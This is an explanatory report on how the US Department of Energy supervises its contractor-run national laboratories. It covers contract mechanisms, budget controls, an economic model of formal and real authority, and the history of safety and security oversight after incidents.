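# Government direction and operator autonomy in the oversight of Department of Energy laboratories

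## Who owns, runs and supervises a Department of Energy laboratory?

The national laboratories of the United States Department of Energy (DOE) are 17 research institutions whose staff design nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and supercomputers, and develop energy technology. The federal government owns all 17 but runs only one. Universities, companies and partnerships between them run the other 16 under contract. In fiscal year 2014 the laboratories employed over 55,000 people on a total budget of $14.3 billion, of which $11.7 billion came from the department, according to *Volume 1* of the final report of a commission that Congress ordered to review the laboratories (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015).

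The department answers to Congress for what happens at its laboratories, but most of the people who understand the work best are not its employees. Reviewers have disagreed for more than thirty years about how closely the department should supervise the laboratories. The disagreement stems partly from the contracts, which give the department good reasons not to interfere with the operator but also the right to intervene.

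### Government property, hired management

The arrangement dates from the Second World War. The Army lacked the scientists and engineers it needed for the Manhattan Project, the effort to build the first nuclear weapons, so it paid for the sites and hired outsiders to run them. The University of California ran Los Alamos, for example, and the chemical company DuPont ran the Hanford plutonium works. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of DOE, and formalised the management and operating contract under which outside organisations still run the laboratories.

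The organisation that holds such a contract is the operator, which is distinct from the laboratory itself. At Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, the operator is UChicago Argonne LLC, a company formed with the University of Chicago, whose president chairs its board. The company has run Argonne under contract since 2006 and began a new five-year term on 1 October 2026, according to *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026). Glauthier and colleagues thought the distinction mattered because a laboratory answers only to the government, while an operator also has partners, sometimes shareholders, and a reputation to protect elsewhere. In their view, DOE's contracts secured good laboratory managers but did little to involve the parent organisations.

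All 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a status that comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. Under the FAR's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC meets a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. It gets access to government facilities, employees, and sensitive and proprietary data that an ordinary contractor does not. In return, it must work in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, the agency responsible for it. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. The rules encourage long relationships because continuity attracts good people.

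Sponsors also have obligations, detailed in Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions of these rules. A sponsoring agreement runs for at most five years at a time, and before extending it the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center and how well the center performs. To establish a center, the government must have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the center's work adequately and objectively, and each review must confirm that it still does. A sponsor that no longer has the technical staff to make that evaluation therefore fails a requirement of the model, however much it trusts the operator.

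DOE establishes its relationship with a laboratory's operator through a management and operating contract. The FAR's *Subpart 17.6* (2026) defines this as an agreement to operate, maintain or support a government-owned or government-controlled research, production or testing site that mainly serves the agency's major programs. Only agencies with the necessary legal authority, including DOE, may use these contracts, and the head of the agency must authorise each one in writing. The operator may not supervise government employees, determine basic government policy or exercise police powers beyond guarding the site.

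Work of this kind takes rare expertise and continuity of staff, so the government often has little ability to hold a competition or replace a contractor. The subpart therefore requires officials to take "extraordinary steps" to check an operator before signing, and requires the contract to reserve "broad and continuing rights" for the government to involve itself in technical and managerial decisions. The contracting officer must also review each contract at least once every five years to see whether performance or cost could meaningfully improve.

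DOE pays laboratory operators through cost-reimbursement contracts, which the older text of FAR Part 35 treats as the usual choice for research because nobody can precisely specify a discovery or estimate its cost with much confidence. DOE covers the operator's allowable costs and adds a fee, part of which may depend on a yearly rating. The fee has to cover what the government will not reimburse, such as employee scholarships and contributions to the local community. The operator therefore risks little of its own money when a project overruns. The government carries most of that risk, which gives it a reason to monitor the operator that a fixed-price buyer would not have.

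The wording of these rules is changing. In 2025 the Trump administration began to rewrite the FAR, and DOE adopted the new text ahead of formal rulemaking. The Department of Energy's *PF 2025-52 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 35* (2025) covers research centers. Its *PF 2026-01 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 17* (2025), which took effect on 3 November 2025, covers management and operating contracts. Most of the substance remains under new numbers. Schwabe's *Part 17* (2025), a comparison of the two versions, shows that the notable cut is the passage on how to recognise a management and operating contract, including the statement that the government must keep a "special, close relationship" with the contractor. The new text keeps the government's right to involve itself in technical decisions.

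Formal rulemaking is not finished. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) describes four rules proposed in June 2026, none of which covers either part. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced two further packages to cover the rest.

### "What" and "how"

Glauthier and colleagues write that the government is meant to set the "what", meaning the program's goals and direction, while the operator and its laboratory determine "how" to reach them. Subpart 17.6 does not make this distinction. The division is better understood as a norm of restraint in how the department ought to use its broad contractual rights, and an official who ignores it does not breach the subpart.

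For example, the program to extend the life of the W76-1, a nuclear warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles, aimed to increase its service life from 20 years to 60, deal with known ageing problems, add safety and security features, and keep the cost manageable, all without a nuclear test. Under the rule, the government sets these goals and the weapons laboratories decide how to meet them, including which components to redesign, which experiments to run and how far to trust a simulation. The laboratories worked with computer manufacturers to develop the machines and codes needed to show, without a nuclear test, that an old and partly rebuilt warhead will work.

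The line is not firm even in this example. A budget limit looks like a "what", but it becomes a "how" when it determines which experiments the laboratory can afford. A rule for handling explosives is a "how", but no government would leave it entirely to a contractor. The codified Subpart 17.6 lists safety, security and cost control among the areas that call for close contact. Laboratory directors also control one pot of discretionary money for exploratory research, yet Congress requires DOE by law to review every project that money funds. Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues (2015), in *Interim Report*, counted 1,662 such projects in fiscal year 2014 and suspected that reviewing each one cost too much.

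### What stays when the operator leaves

When a laboratory's operator is replaced, a new organisation takes over the contract and usually installs its own senior managers, but most of the scientists, technicians and guards stay in the same jobs. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) describes this pattern at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that has overseen the nuclear weapons complex since 2000. The workforce is kept on deliberately, because the work depends on long first-hand experience across several technical disciplines. The codified FAR also lists the need to protect an orderly transition of personnel as one of the characteristics of a management and operating contract.

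A laboratory therefore keeps the knowledge that makes it valuable, and many of its habits, when DOE dismisses its operator. DOE cannot replace the whole laboratory and start again.

The small number of federal staff also limits what they can observe directly. In 2020 the NNSA's laboratories, plants and test site had more than 55,000 contractor employees and about 1,900 federal employees, a ratio of roughly 29 to one, and not all of the federal employees were overseers. The agency therefore has to rely on operators' own accounts for most of what it knows about the sites.

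### The supervisors

A task force of the Secretary of Energy's advisory board, cited by Glauthier and colleagues, counted six groups with a role in managing a laboratory, including the laboratory director's team and the operator.

The closest federal supervisor is the site office, which the NNSA calls a field office. Its staff work at or near the laboratory, manage the contract and follow the operator's activities day to day. Savannah River has two site offices, one for the department's environmental clean-up office and one for the NNSA. At Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, federal staff made more than 1,000 walkthroughs a year in addition to their formal assessments. The commission recommended that everyone in a site office, including the contracting officers, report to its manager, which suggests that the chain of command was unclear even within a single office.

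Support centers supply specialists, such as real-estate lawyers, whom no single site needs full time. Some centers also had the power to approve or reject a laboratory's decisions. The commission wanted that power moved to the site offices or headquarters, and an advisory letter published by the Department of Energy (2016) found merit in the idea.

The program offices at headquarters are above the site offices. They define the research programs, pay for them and assess the results. Each laboratory has one program office as its steward. In 2015 the Office of Science, which mostly funds unclassified basic research, was steward of ten laboratories, and the NNSA was steward of three: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The offices for renewable energy, nuclear energy, fossil energy and environmental clean-up had one each. A steward is seldom its laboratory's only customer. In fiscal year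 2014, DOE supplied $1.8 billion of Sandia's $2.75 billion budget, and the rest came from customers outside DOE.

Several bodies outside this chain of command also inspect the laboratories. Within the department, the Office of Enterprise Assessments examines nuclear and industrial safety, physical security and cybersecurity on behalf of the Secretary, independently of the program offices. The Inspector General looks for waste, fraud and abuse, and can change how the department behaves without issuing orders. For example, after a series of audits criticized the cost of posting laboratory staff to Washington, DOE discouraged such postings, although the commission judged that their long-term benefits far outweighed the expense.

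The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the department for Congress but cannot give orders to operators. In 2015 it found that the NNSA had not fully worked out how its field offices should use the information that operators produce about their own performance. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created in 1988, covers only safety at DOE's defence nuclear facilities, which include buildings at the weapons laboratories but exclude most of the science laboratories. The board cannot give orders to operators either. It sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must respond publicly but may reject them.

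Congress can, in effect, direct the laboratories through the budget. In fiscal year 2014 the appropriation for nuclear weapons contained 70 separate program lines, which the department then divided into 321 budget codes. The NNSA needed congressional approval to move more than $5 million or 10 per cent of the funding, whichever was lower, between the main legal categories, and it reported that each approval took three to six months. Congress also commissions reviews. Glauthier and colleagues counted more than 50 studies of the laboratories in four decades, by many groups.

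### The laboratory that the government runs itself

The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), which works mainly on fossil fuels and has sites in Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Oregon. Federal employees run it, so it has no outside operator and no site office to supervise one. NETL also differs in how its funding is used. In 2015, only about a tenth supported research at the laboratory itself, and the rest went to outside recipients or to managing programs for the department's fossil energy office.

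Glauthier and colleagues thought that this mixture distracted the director from research, and that NETL had not consistently matched the best of the other laboratories. They recommended splitting NETL in two. The smaller, research part would keep the name, and its staff would at first remain federal employees. They recommended that DOE then consider turning that part into a contractor-operated FFRDC like the other 16 laboratories. The commission thought those laboratories recruited better people and had stronger ties to universities. Unions objected, and in comments published by the Department of Energy (2015), the West Virginia branch of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, asked the commission to reconsider in light of NETL's "outstanding history of performance" under federal operation.

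The commission's case for the split was stronger than its case for changing the operator. NETL differed from the other laboratories in both its federal management and its large contracting business, so a weaker research record could be due to either. The commission also reported that NETL, under federal management, had made significant gains in research quality and productivity through a collaboration with nearby universities that ended in 2014.

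DOE chose a smaller change in its 2016 response. E&E News reported that DOE planned to merge the management of NETL's in-house research with that of the research it funded elsewhere, to give research more attention. NETL is still the only one of the 17 laboratories that the government runs itself.

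## Which decisions does the department actually control?

At the 16 laboratories with outside operators, federal officials act through the contract and rarely give orders to scientists. They assign each year's work, divide up the money, add rules, approve senior appointments, ask for records and sometimes order work to stop. They also influence operators through fees, and construction projects require separate approvals. Each of these powers belongs to a particular official or body, but the holder doesn't always determine what happens, because an official who lacks the time or knowledge to refuse a proposal will usually approve it.

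### Work authorizations

A management and operating contract runs for years and describes the work only in broad terms. A work authorization specifies the tasks for one fiscal year, and DOE's acquisition rules require one before the operator starts work or incurs costs. GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2021) counted an average of 94 work authorizations a year at the NNSA in fiscal years 2018 to 2020. Those for 2020 covered more than $14 billion.

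The authorization is usually two pages of budget figures and standard wording. An implementation plan, usually ten pages or more, describes the tasks and how the agency will judge the results. A program office at headquarters writes the draft. The contracting officer at the field office passes it to the operator, who can ask for changes to the scope, schedule or estimated cost. The operator signs the agreed version, followed by the contracting officer, whose signature alone legally authorizes the work.

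The operator therefore cannot start a new task alone, but it can withhold its signature. In 2019 the NNSA changed the scope and funding of its tritium and plutonium programs at Savannah River weeks before the fiscal year began. The operator refused to sign until the agency had added the changes to the documents.

Late authorizations can turn this control into a formality. An NNSA working group had recommended that program offices send out drafts by 15 August, ahead of the fiscal year's start on 1 October, but the agency never made the August date compulsory. Five of the seven field offices and five of the seven operators told GAO that they had not finished all their authorizations before fiscal year 2020 began. An operator that works without an authorization risks having to pay for the work itself. At Savannah River, the operator protected itself by drafting its own temporary "stop-gap" orders,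 with advice from the field office, which the contracting officer then signed.

The annual evaluations also contained little detail about the authorizations. Of the 21 offices and operators that GAO surveyed, 20 called the authorizations important for setting the expectations against which to monitor performance. Yet GAO found 49 references to authorizations in the 14 evaluations it read, and 40 of them were stock phrases. Only one evaluation stated that an operator had met every deliverable in a particular authorization, and it did not describe the deliverables. NNSA officials confirmed that they generally could not trace a rating back to these expectations. They did track milestones in other systems, so they may still have checked the work, but someone reading the evaluations later could seldom tell whether an operator had done what the authorization required.

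### Budget categories

DOE adds budget codes below the program lines that Congress sets, then divides the money again when it sends it to individual sites. Glauthier and colleagues published the department's counts for fiscal year 2014, some of which appear below.

| Funding | Appropriations | Program lines set by Congress | DOE budget codes | Allotments to sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 70 | 321 | 1,278 |
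| Office of Science | 3 | 26 | 253 | 1,054 |
| Energy efficiency and renewable energy | 3 | 18 | 84 | 553 |

By the time the weapons money reached the sites, it was divided into about 18 times as many parts as Congress had created. Officials had 2,369 allotments to manage, counting money left from earlier years. The department does much of this dividing, although laboratories often blame Congress for it. The Office of Science had far fewer congressional lines than the weapons program but split each into almost ten codes on average, compared with fewer than five for weapons.

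The budget compartments determine what a laboratory can do without asking permission. Suppose a team finishes a materials test under budget and wants to spend the savings on a related computer simulation. If the same allotment covers both, the laboratory can go ahead. If they fall under different DOE codes, the laboratory may need the department's formal approval. A large transfer between the main legal categories needs the consent of Congress, which can take months. Glauthier and colleagues wanted laboratories to be able to notify DOE, rather than seek its approval, when making legally permitted transfers between closely related research areas.

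The controls tighten under a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds the government when Congress has not passed a full budget. A change in the law in fiscal year 2012 moved the legal limits in these periods down to individual program lines. In one case DOE staff described to the commission, the number of control categories rose from 30 to over 300.

These categories give officials firm control over how much a laboratory spends on each purpose, but little knowledge of whether the work is good. An official can confirm that the money went to the right code without understanding the experiment. In 2014 the renewable energy office told its managers to double the size of each block of funding, halve the number of blocks and set one milestone per quarter. Officials would make fewer small decisions, but every 12 to 18 months they would have to judge the research and decide whether the project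 should continue.

The laboratories use competition and peer review to choose which projects to fund with their directors' discretionary research money. DOE interprets the law to require its site office and headquarters each to approve every project too. The commission thought individual federal approval went against the idea of a trusted partnership, but both the laboratories and headquarters told it the process was not burdensome. That could mean officials check the projects efficiently or approve almost everything. The number of projects they reject or change would be better evidence of control than the number they review.

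Withholding money, by contrast, has immediate effects. In February 2025, after President Trump ordered a spending freeze, the director of Argonne told Congress that the laboratory had suspended $37 million of research, affecting about 140 staff. Zhang (2025), in *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders*, also reported that Lawrence Livermore had lost funding for a $7 million project on the resilience of the electricity grid. Los Alamos, however, reported only $200,000 affected, and the director of Idaho National Laboratory expected no effect.

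### Directives in the contract

DOE also uses directives to control how laboratories handle matters such as security, safety and personnel. A standard contract clause, *Laws, regulations, and DOE directives* (2000), requires the operator to follow the directives on an attached list, known as List B. Laws and regulations bind the operator whether or not they appear in the contract.

The contracting officer can add, change or remove a requirement on List B without the operator's agreement. The officer must first give written notice, and the operator then has 30 days to describe the likely effects on cost, schedule and technical performance. If the officer goes ahead, he or she must tell the operator at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The two sides may adjust the contract's cost or schedule to account for the change.

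The operator still has influence because it estimates what a new rule would cost. A contracting officer who cannot check that estimate must either trust it or impose the rule without knowing the consequences. For environmental, safety and health rules, the clause also allows a more cooperative method, in which staff use a DOE-approved process to assess the hazards of a particular job and propose rules to suit it. Once DOE approves those rules, they replace the general requirements on the list.

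Writing rules into a contract also constrains the department's own officials. At the February 2025 hearing, a member of Congress asked whether the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had contacted the laboratories, and the directors said it had not. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said that directors follow DOE's instructions about who may use their internal systems, but their contracts require them to meet security requirements first. He said that removing or waiving the security orders might allow access another way, but the orders were still in place. An official who wants to bypass a listed rule therefore has to change or waive it, which leaves a record.

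A directive can also become outdated. Glauthier and colleagues found that some industry construction standards were newer than DOE's. Outside builders had often trained on the newer standards, so a laboratory could technically breach its contract when they followed them. In such a case, compliance with the list is a poor measure of whether the work is safe or well built.

### People, records and stop-work orders

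The department can block changes to a laboratory's most important posts, though it does not appoint the managers. Under Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Clause I.108* (2026), the operator must give 15 days' notice before it removes, replaces or reassigns anyone on the contract's list of key personnel. It must also explain the change, supply the résumé of any proposed replacement and obtain the contracting officer's written approval. The one exception is that the operator may remove or suspend someone at once to maintain standards of competence, conduct or integrity, if it tells the contracting officer before or when it acts.

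This gives DOE a veto, but the operator finds the candidates and knows them better. The veto is strongest when officials already know the people involved or have a clear reason to object. Otherwise, they rely on a résumé and the operator's account of it.

Access to records is also a control, because it determines how well officials can use the others. The operator's duty of full disclosure gives the department a broad right to information, but its ability to use that information is less certain. When GAO asked the NNSA for all its work authorizations for two fiscal years, the agency took about nine months to confirm that it had supplied a complete set, even though these were its own contract documents. None of its seven program offices, and only two of its seven field offices, reported keeping the authorizations in the department's official filing system. Some officials did not know that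 they had to, and others complained that the system was slow or that operators could not use it.

GAO had warned about the same weakness in 2018. Nextgov's *GAO: NNSA needs better contract oversight* described an example that GAO took from a 2014 inspector general's report. Because paperwork was missing, the NNSA accepted nuclear weapon components that did not meet its specifications, which delayed production by a year and added $20 million to $25 million in costs. The right to see documents did not help officials who could not find them or did not know they were missing.

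The department's most forceful control is an order to stop work. Under *Section F.4* of Brookhaven National Laboratory's contract, any DOE employee may stop work if the operator's conduct causes substantial harm or imminent danger to people or the environment. Only the contracting officer may stop work for any other reason, so a program manager who dislikes an experiment does not have the authority to shut it down.

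A stop-work order is hard to reduce to a formality, although it depends on someone noticing the problem. It can end a bad experiment but cannot produce a good one. Its effects can spread well beyond the halted project. In May 2025 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado laid off 114 people and blamed a combination of stop-work orders from federal agencies, new directives and budget changes (Marshall, 2025, *National Renewable Energy Laboratory slashes 114 jobs*). The laboratory did not say how much each had contributed. It has since become the National Laboratory of the Rockies, and Taylor and McKenzie, in *Layoffs hit National Laboratory of the Rockies*, reported at least 130 further layoffs in February 2026.

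### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples include the relationships between a board and its managers and between a thesis adviser and a student. Applying the model to DOE is this report's own interpretation.

In the model, a sponsor chooses one of several projects or none. The operator investigates the projects and recommends one. The projects all look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither side wants to pick blindly. Each side can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The sponsor succeeds with probability E and the operator with probability e. The two sides may prefer different projects.

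If the sponsor learns the facts, it chooses the project it prefers. If only the operator learns them, the operator proposes the project it prefers. The sponsor could refuse, but it approves because it expects the proposal to be better than doing nothing and has no alternative to suggest. If neither learns the facts, no project goes ahead. The operator's preference therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the sponsor learns the facts and e is the probability that the operator does.

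Suppose that E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. These are invented figures, chosen to represent an operator that knows much more than its sponsor:

- The sponsor makes an informed choice 20 per cent of the time.
- The operator's preference prevails 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time.
- Neither side is informed, and nothing happens, 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent of the time.

The sponsor keeps the right to decide throughout, yet the operator chooses 78 per cent of the projects that go ahead.

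Whether this harms the sponsor depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. Let α be the share of its best possible result that the sponsor can expect from the operator's favourite project. Leaving aside the cost of learning, the sponsor can expect a share E + (1 − E)eα of its best result. With the figures above and closely matched interests (α = 0.9), that share is about 0.85. If α is 0.5, the share falls to 0.56.

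Hiring experts makes the sponsor better informed, but it can also reduce the operator's effort to learn. The operator's own research affects the choice only when the sponsor is uninformed, so its reward for extra effort is proportional to 1 − E. If the sponsor's new experts raise E from 0.2 to 0.5, that reward falls by more than a third. Suppose the operator's effort, e, falls in the same proportion, from 0.9 to about 0.56. The sponsor's expected result then falls from 0.85 to 0.75 if the two have closely matched interests, but rises from 0.56 to 0.64 if α is 0.5 and the sponsor has more reason to distrust the operator.

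The size of this effect at a real laboratory is uncertain. Scientists also work out of curiosity and for their reputations, so they may keep investigating even if officials often overrule them. In the model, knowledge is useful only for choosing projects, but a well-informed official might also help a laboratory do its research better.

Aghion and Tirole limit the argument to cases where nobody knows at the outset which choice is best. When both sides already know what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking improves behaviour. By this logic, DOE can closely inspect accounts, guard forces and the handling of explosives without discouraging research, but it should be slower to overrule a laboratory's choice of experiment. If one of the options would harm an uninformed sponsor, the sponsor can still withhold approval until the operator produces evidence that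 it is not proposing that option.

Several other results in the model match the department's circumstances. A sponsor with too many operators or projects to supervise learns less about each and approves more on trust. A sponsor in a hurry, such as a contracting officer who receives a draft authorization in September, investigates less. The effect of several supervisors is less predictable. If their goals differ, each may block the operator's plans, or the operator may play one off against another. Both seem possible at DOE, where program offices, site offices and Congress all have a say. Glauthier and colleagues repeated a saying that almost anyone in the department's chain of approval can say no, but only the top can say yes.

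In the model, an operator may also have reason to withhold early information that would make the sponsor's own investigation easier, because sharing it makes the sponsor more likely to take over the decision. Let β be the share of its own best result that the operator can expect when the sponsor chooses. In the basic model, the operator gains from sharing only if β is greater than e, its chance of learning the facts. An operator with a 0.9 chance would therefore help only a sponsor whose choices gave it more than 90 per cent of what it wanted. If the operator held the formal right to decide, it could share the information without fear of losing control.

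Glauthier and colleagues described this kind of behaviour. Laboratories that did not fully trust DOE concealed some of their contacts with Congress and other agencies, reported emerging problems late and started some new programs out of DOE's sight. DOE responded with more milestones, budget limits and rules. The commission proposed that DOE and each laboratory agree on a short annual operating plan, and that the laboratory then get more freedom to carry it out in return for openness. This is close to the model's solution, although a plan is easier to withdraw than a legal right, and a wary operator might still withhold information.

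### The department's capacity to judge

The value of E depends on the department's staff, and reviewers doubted their preparation long before the 2025 cuts. Glauthier and colleagues agreed with a 2014 congressional panel that DOE lacked the career programs to build a workforce with the necessary technical and managerial skills. DOE gave too little weight to technical training and experience, and too few headquarters staff had worked in the field.

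The commission recommended moving people in every direction between headquarters, the field offices and the laboratories. DOE had recently begun sending headquarters executives to the field, but concern about cost still discouraged postings from the laboratories to Washington. An official who spends a year at a site learns how its decisions work in practice, and a visiting scientist brings current technical knowledge to headquarters. The scientist may also be loyal to the laboratory, so DOE could not rely on such visitors alone for independent judgement.

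In 2025 the department lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees, over a fifth, through resignation programs, retirements and other personnel actions. A government-wide hiring freeze from January to October limited its ability to replace them. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) warned that the changes could leave significant skill gaps in a department whose work is highly technical. Officials responded that they were prioritizing critical posts and offering recruitment incentives. The department also began a pilot program to rotate senior executives between functions, which may make them more versatile but does not replace lost specialists.

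The total covers the whole department, so it does not show how much laboratory supervision suffered. If the departures cut E in the earlier example from 0.2 to 0.1 and the operator's effort stayed the same, the operator's preference would prevail 81 per cent of the time instead of 72. The operator might also work harder on its research proposals, knowing that officials would overrule fewer of them. But the departures could also leave fewer people to check accounts, inspect hazardous work and question cost estimates, and looking less closely at those tasks brings no compensating gain in the model.

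## Why did oversight become so detailed, and what does it cost?

Most of the rules in the laboratories' contracts were added one at a time, after something had gone wrong. In January 2026 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told a conference that regulations typically followed particular incidents and were hard to remove later, even when they had become a burden. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Lawrence Livermore, replies in *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* that many of those incidents were serious accidents or security breaches. Both sides agree on where the rules came from but disagree about whether they are still worth the burden.

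### How one accident becomes a rule for every site

DOE's revised order on "operating experience" (DOE 2026) sets out a formal procedure for passing on lessons. An operator reports an accident, and specialists at headquarters decide whether it matters elsewhere. For the most serious events, the Deputy Secretary issues a notice, and the under secretaries must reply with the actions taken or planned, the dates and confirmation that the work is complete. For less serious problems, DOE issues notices that either require action from most sites but only recommend it to NNSA sites, or simply alert managers. Operators must check all these notices for relevance to their own sites.

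A directive is less targeted, because it puts the same requirement into the contract of every site that does that kind of work. Officials still have reasons to prefer one. Headquarters seldom knows which other laboratories share a weakness, and with a uniform rule it doesn't have to find out. The rule also shows Congress that the department has acted. Removing the rule later is riskier for an official than keeping it, because if an accident follows, everyone can see who signed the cancellation. The laboratory pays for a useless rule out of its budget, and nobody can point to the accidents that a good rule prevented.

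If this explanation is right, rules should spread to sites where nothing failed, follow public scandal more closely than actual harm, and be cut back only when someone outside the responsible offices pushes for it. The record mostly supports these predictions.

### From light supervision to Tiger Teams

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the sites until 1975, supervised them lightly. It set production targets and research budgets, left most methods to the operators, and regulated the safety of its own sites, often in secret. This helped the operators work quickly, but it hid serious failures. In January 1961 an explosion at SL-1, a small Army reactor at the commission's Idaho site, killed its three-man crew. In 1969 a fire broke out at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of warheads. Outside scientists then tested the surrounding soil and found plutonium beyond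 the plant's boundary, most of it from leaking waste drums, not the fire.

DOE inherited the sites in 1977, along with much of this approach. In 1984 a federal court ruled, contrary to DOE's position, that hazardous-waste law applied to the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 and let DOE fine operators for breaking nuclear safety rules. On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Its operator, Rockwell International, later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. Rockwell had mishandled waste, and DOE had failed to stop it while paying the company performance bonuses.

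Later that month the Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, a retired admiral, announced the Tiger Teams. These large groups of specialists spent weeks at a site, compared its practices with environmental law, workplace safety standards and DOE's own orders, and listed every shortfall they found. The site then had to write a plan to correct them. By 1992 the teams had inspected 35 sites, including science laboratories that had never made weapons.

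The Tiger Teams fit the explanation well. A scandal at one production plant led to inspections at particle-physics laboratories, whose managers complained that the inspectors' lists mixed trivial faults with dangerous ones. But the earlier failures were real, and DOE could not know which other sites had similar problems without inspecting them, so a single round of inspections everywhere was reasonable. Permanent rules for every site are harder to justify on the same grounds, because by then DOE could have used the inspection results to distinguish between sites.

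### The Galvin report and the Brookhaven leak

By 1995 the main complaint was too much supervision. A task force led by Robert Galvin, a former chief executive of Motorola, published *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories*, known as the Galvin report. It blamed Congress and DOE for excessive direction that raised overheads and damaged morale. It proposed that a non-profit corporation take over the laboratories and that outside regulators replace DOE's self-regulation. DOE did not create the corporation, but it cancelled or merged many of its orders in the mid-1990s.

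Rules can therefore be reduced, although an outside review and the Clinton administration's wider campaign to cut federal bureaucracy helped in this case. Much of the task force's evidence came from the laboratories, whose staff had experienced the burden directly but had less reason to look for the benefits of supervision.

In January 1997 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the groundwater near its research reactor. The pool that held the reactor's used fuel had probably been leaking for a decade or more, though the tritium did not reach any drinking-water supply. The laboratory had postponed installing the monitoring wells that would have revealed the leak. GAO reported later that year that DOE's oversight had also failed.

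On 1 May 1997 the Secretary of Energy, Federico Peña, ended the contract of Associated Universities, the consortium that had run Brookhaven since 1947. DOE chose a successor partly for its plans to improve environmental protection and relations with the public, and gave both more weight when judging the operator's performance. The reactor never restarted. DOE closed it permanently in 1999, which left American researchers without one of their main sources of neutrons for studying materials.

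The Brookhaven case supports only part of the explanation. Public anger drove the reaction more than measured harm did, but the heaviest consequences fell on the operator and laboratory involved. The case also shows that detailed requirements can coexist with poor supervision. DOE had carried out a Tiger Team inspection at Brookhaven in 1990, but in 1997 it needed someone to check that the laboratory had drilled the wells.

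### Spies, and disks that never existed

In March 1999 newspapers reported that China had obtained the design of an American warhead, and Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who had become a suspect. Lee had copied secret weapons codes to an unsecured computer network and to portable tapes. The government never proved that he had spied. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised for the conditions of his detention.

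Security had still failed. The laboratory's computers had allowed the codes to be moved onto an open network, and DOE had split responsibility for security among several offices. A presidential advisory panel led by former senator Warren Rudman called the department "a dysfunctional bureaucracy". DOE temporarily shut down classified computing at all three weapons laboratories, restricted foreign visitors and expanded lie-detector testing. In 2003 the National Research Council concluded in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* that such tests were too inaccurate for screening employees, so the evidence for at least one of these controls was weak.

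Congress created the NNSA, which began work in March 2000, to give the weapons laboratories a clearer chain of command, separate from the rest of DOE. Congress also let the agency's administrator set NNSA policies unless the Secretary disapproves, a power that the 2026 directives preserve. This added another source of rules, so a weapons laboratory can face both a departmental order and an NNSA policy on the same subject.

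In early July 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported that two disks of classified data were missing, and on 14 July a laser injured a student's eye. Two days later the laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, stopped nearly all work. The Secretary of Energy then halted classified work that used removable disks and drives throughout the department. DOE's sites later moved these disks and drives into controlled libraries and began using computers without removable storage.

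Early in 2005 investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. Staff had created bar codes for them in advance and recorded the codes in the inventory, so the inventory was wrong, but no secrets were known to have been lost. The department-wide halt was still partly justified, because in July DOE could not tell whether the secrets were safe or whether other sites kept better records. But the operator itself chose the general shutdown. A laboratory that expects severe punishment for the next failure may restrict itself more than its sponsor would have asked.

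The shutdown also led to one of the few official attempts to estimate the cost of such an episode. GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reported estimates of about $121 million from the laboratory and about $370 million from the NNSA. GAO could not establish the true cost because the laboratory had not tracked it separately. Any estimate depends largely on how it counts the salaries of people who stopped research but spent the time on safety reviews or training. Estimates of the cost of everyday oversight across 17 laboratories deserve even less confidence, given that the laboratory and the NNSA differed threefold over a single shutdown.

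### What the burden figures measure

The commission that reviewed the laboratories in 2015 collected counts of the external assessments each received in fiscal year 2014. Lawrence Livermore had 1,000 or more federal walkthroughs a year, or about four every working day.

The number of assessments is a poor measure of the work they require, because some take far more time than others. If each walkthrough takes two hours of one laboratory employee's time, a thousand of them would take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job at a laboratory with several thousand employees. A major review of a nuclear facility might occupy dozens of people for weeks and still count as one assessment.

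Data requests are even harder to compare. One may take five minutes to answer, while another may need figures from every division in a format that no existing system produces. The commission wanted a single point of control for these requests, which would at least help someone notice when two offices were asking for the same thing. The number of approval layers is also an unreliable measure of burden, since even the double approval of discretionary research projects troubled neither the laboratories nor headquarters. One approval that takes three months can do more damage than several that take a day each, especially if a team or an expensive machine sits idle while waiting.

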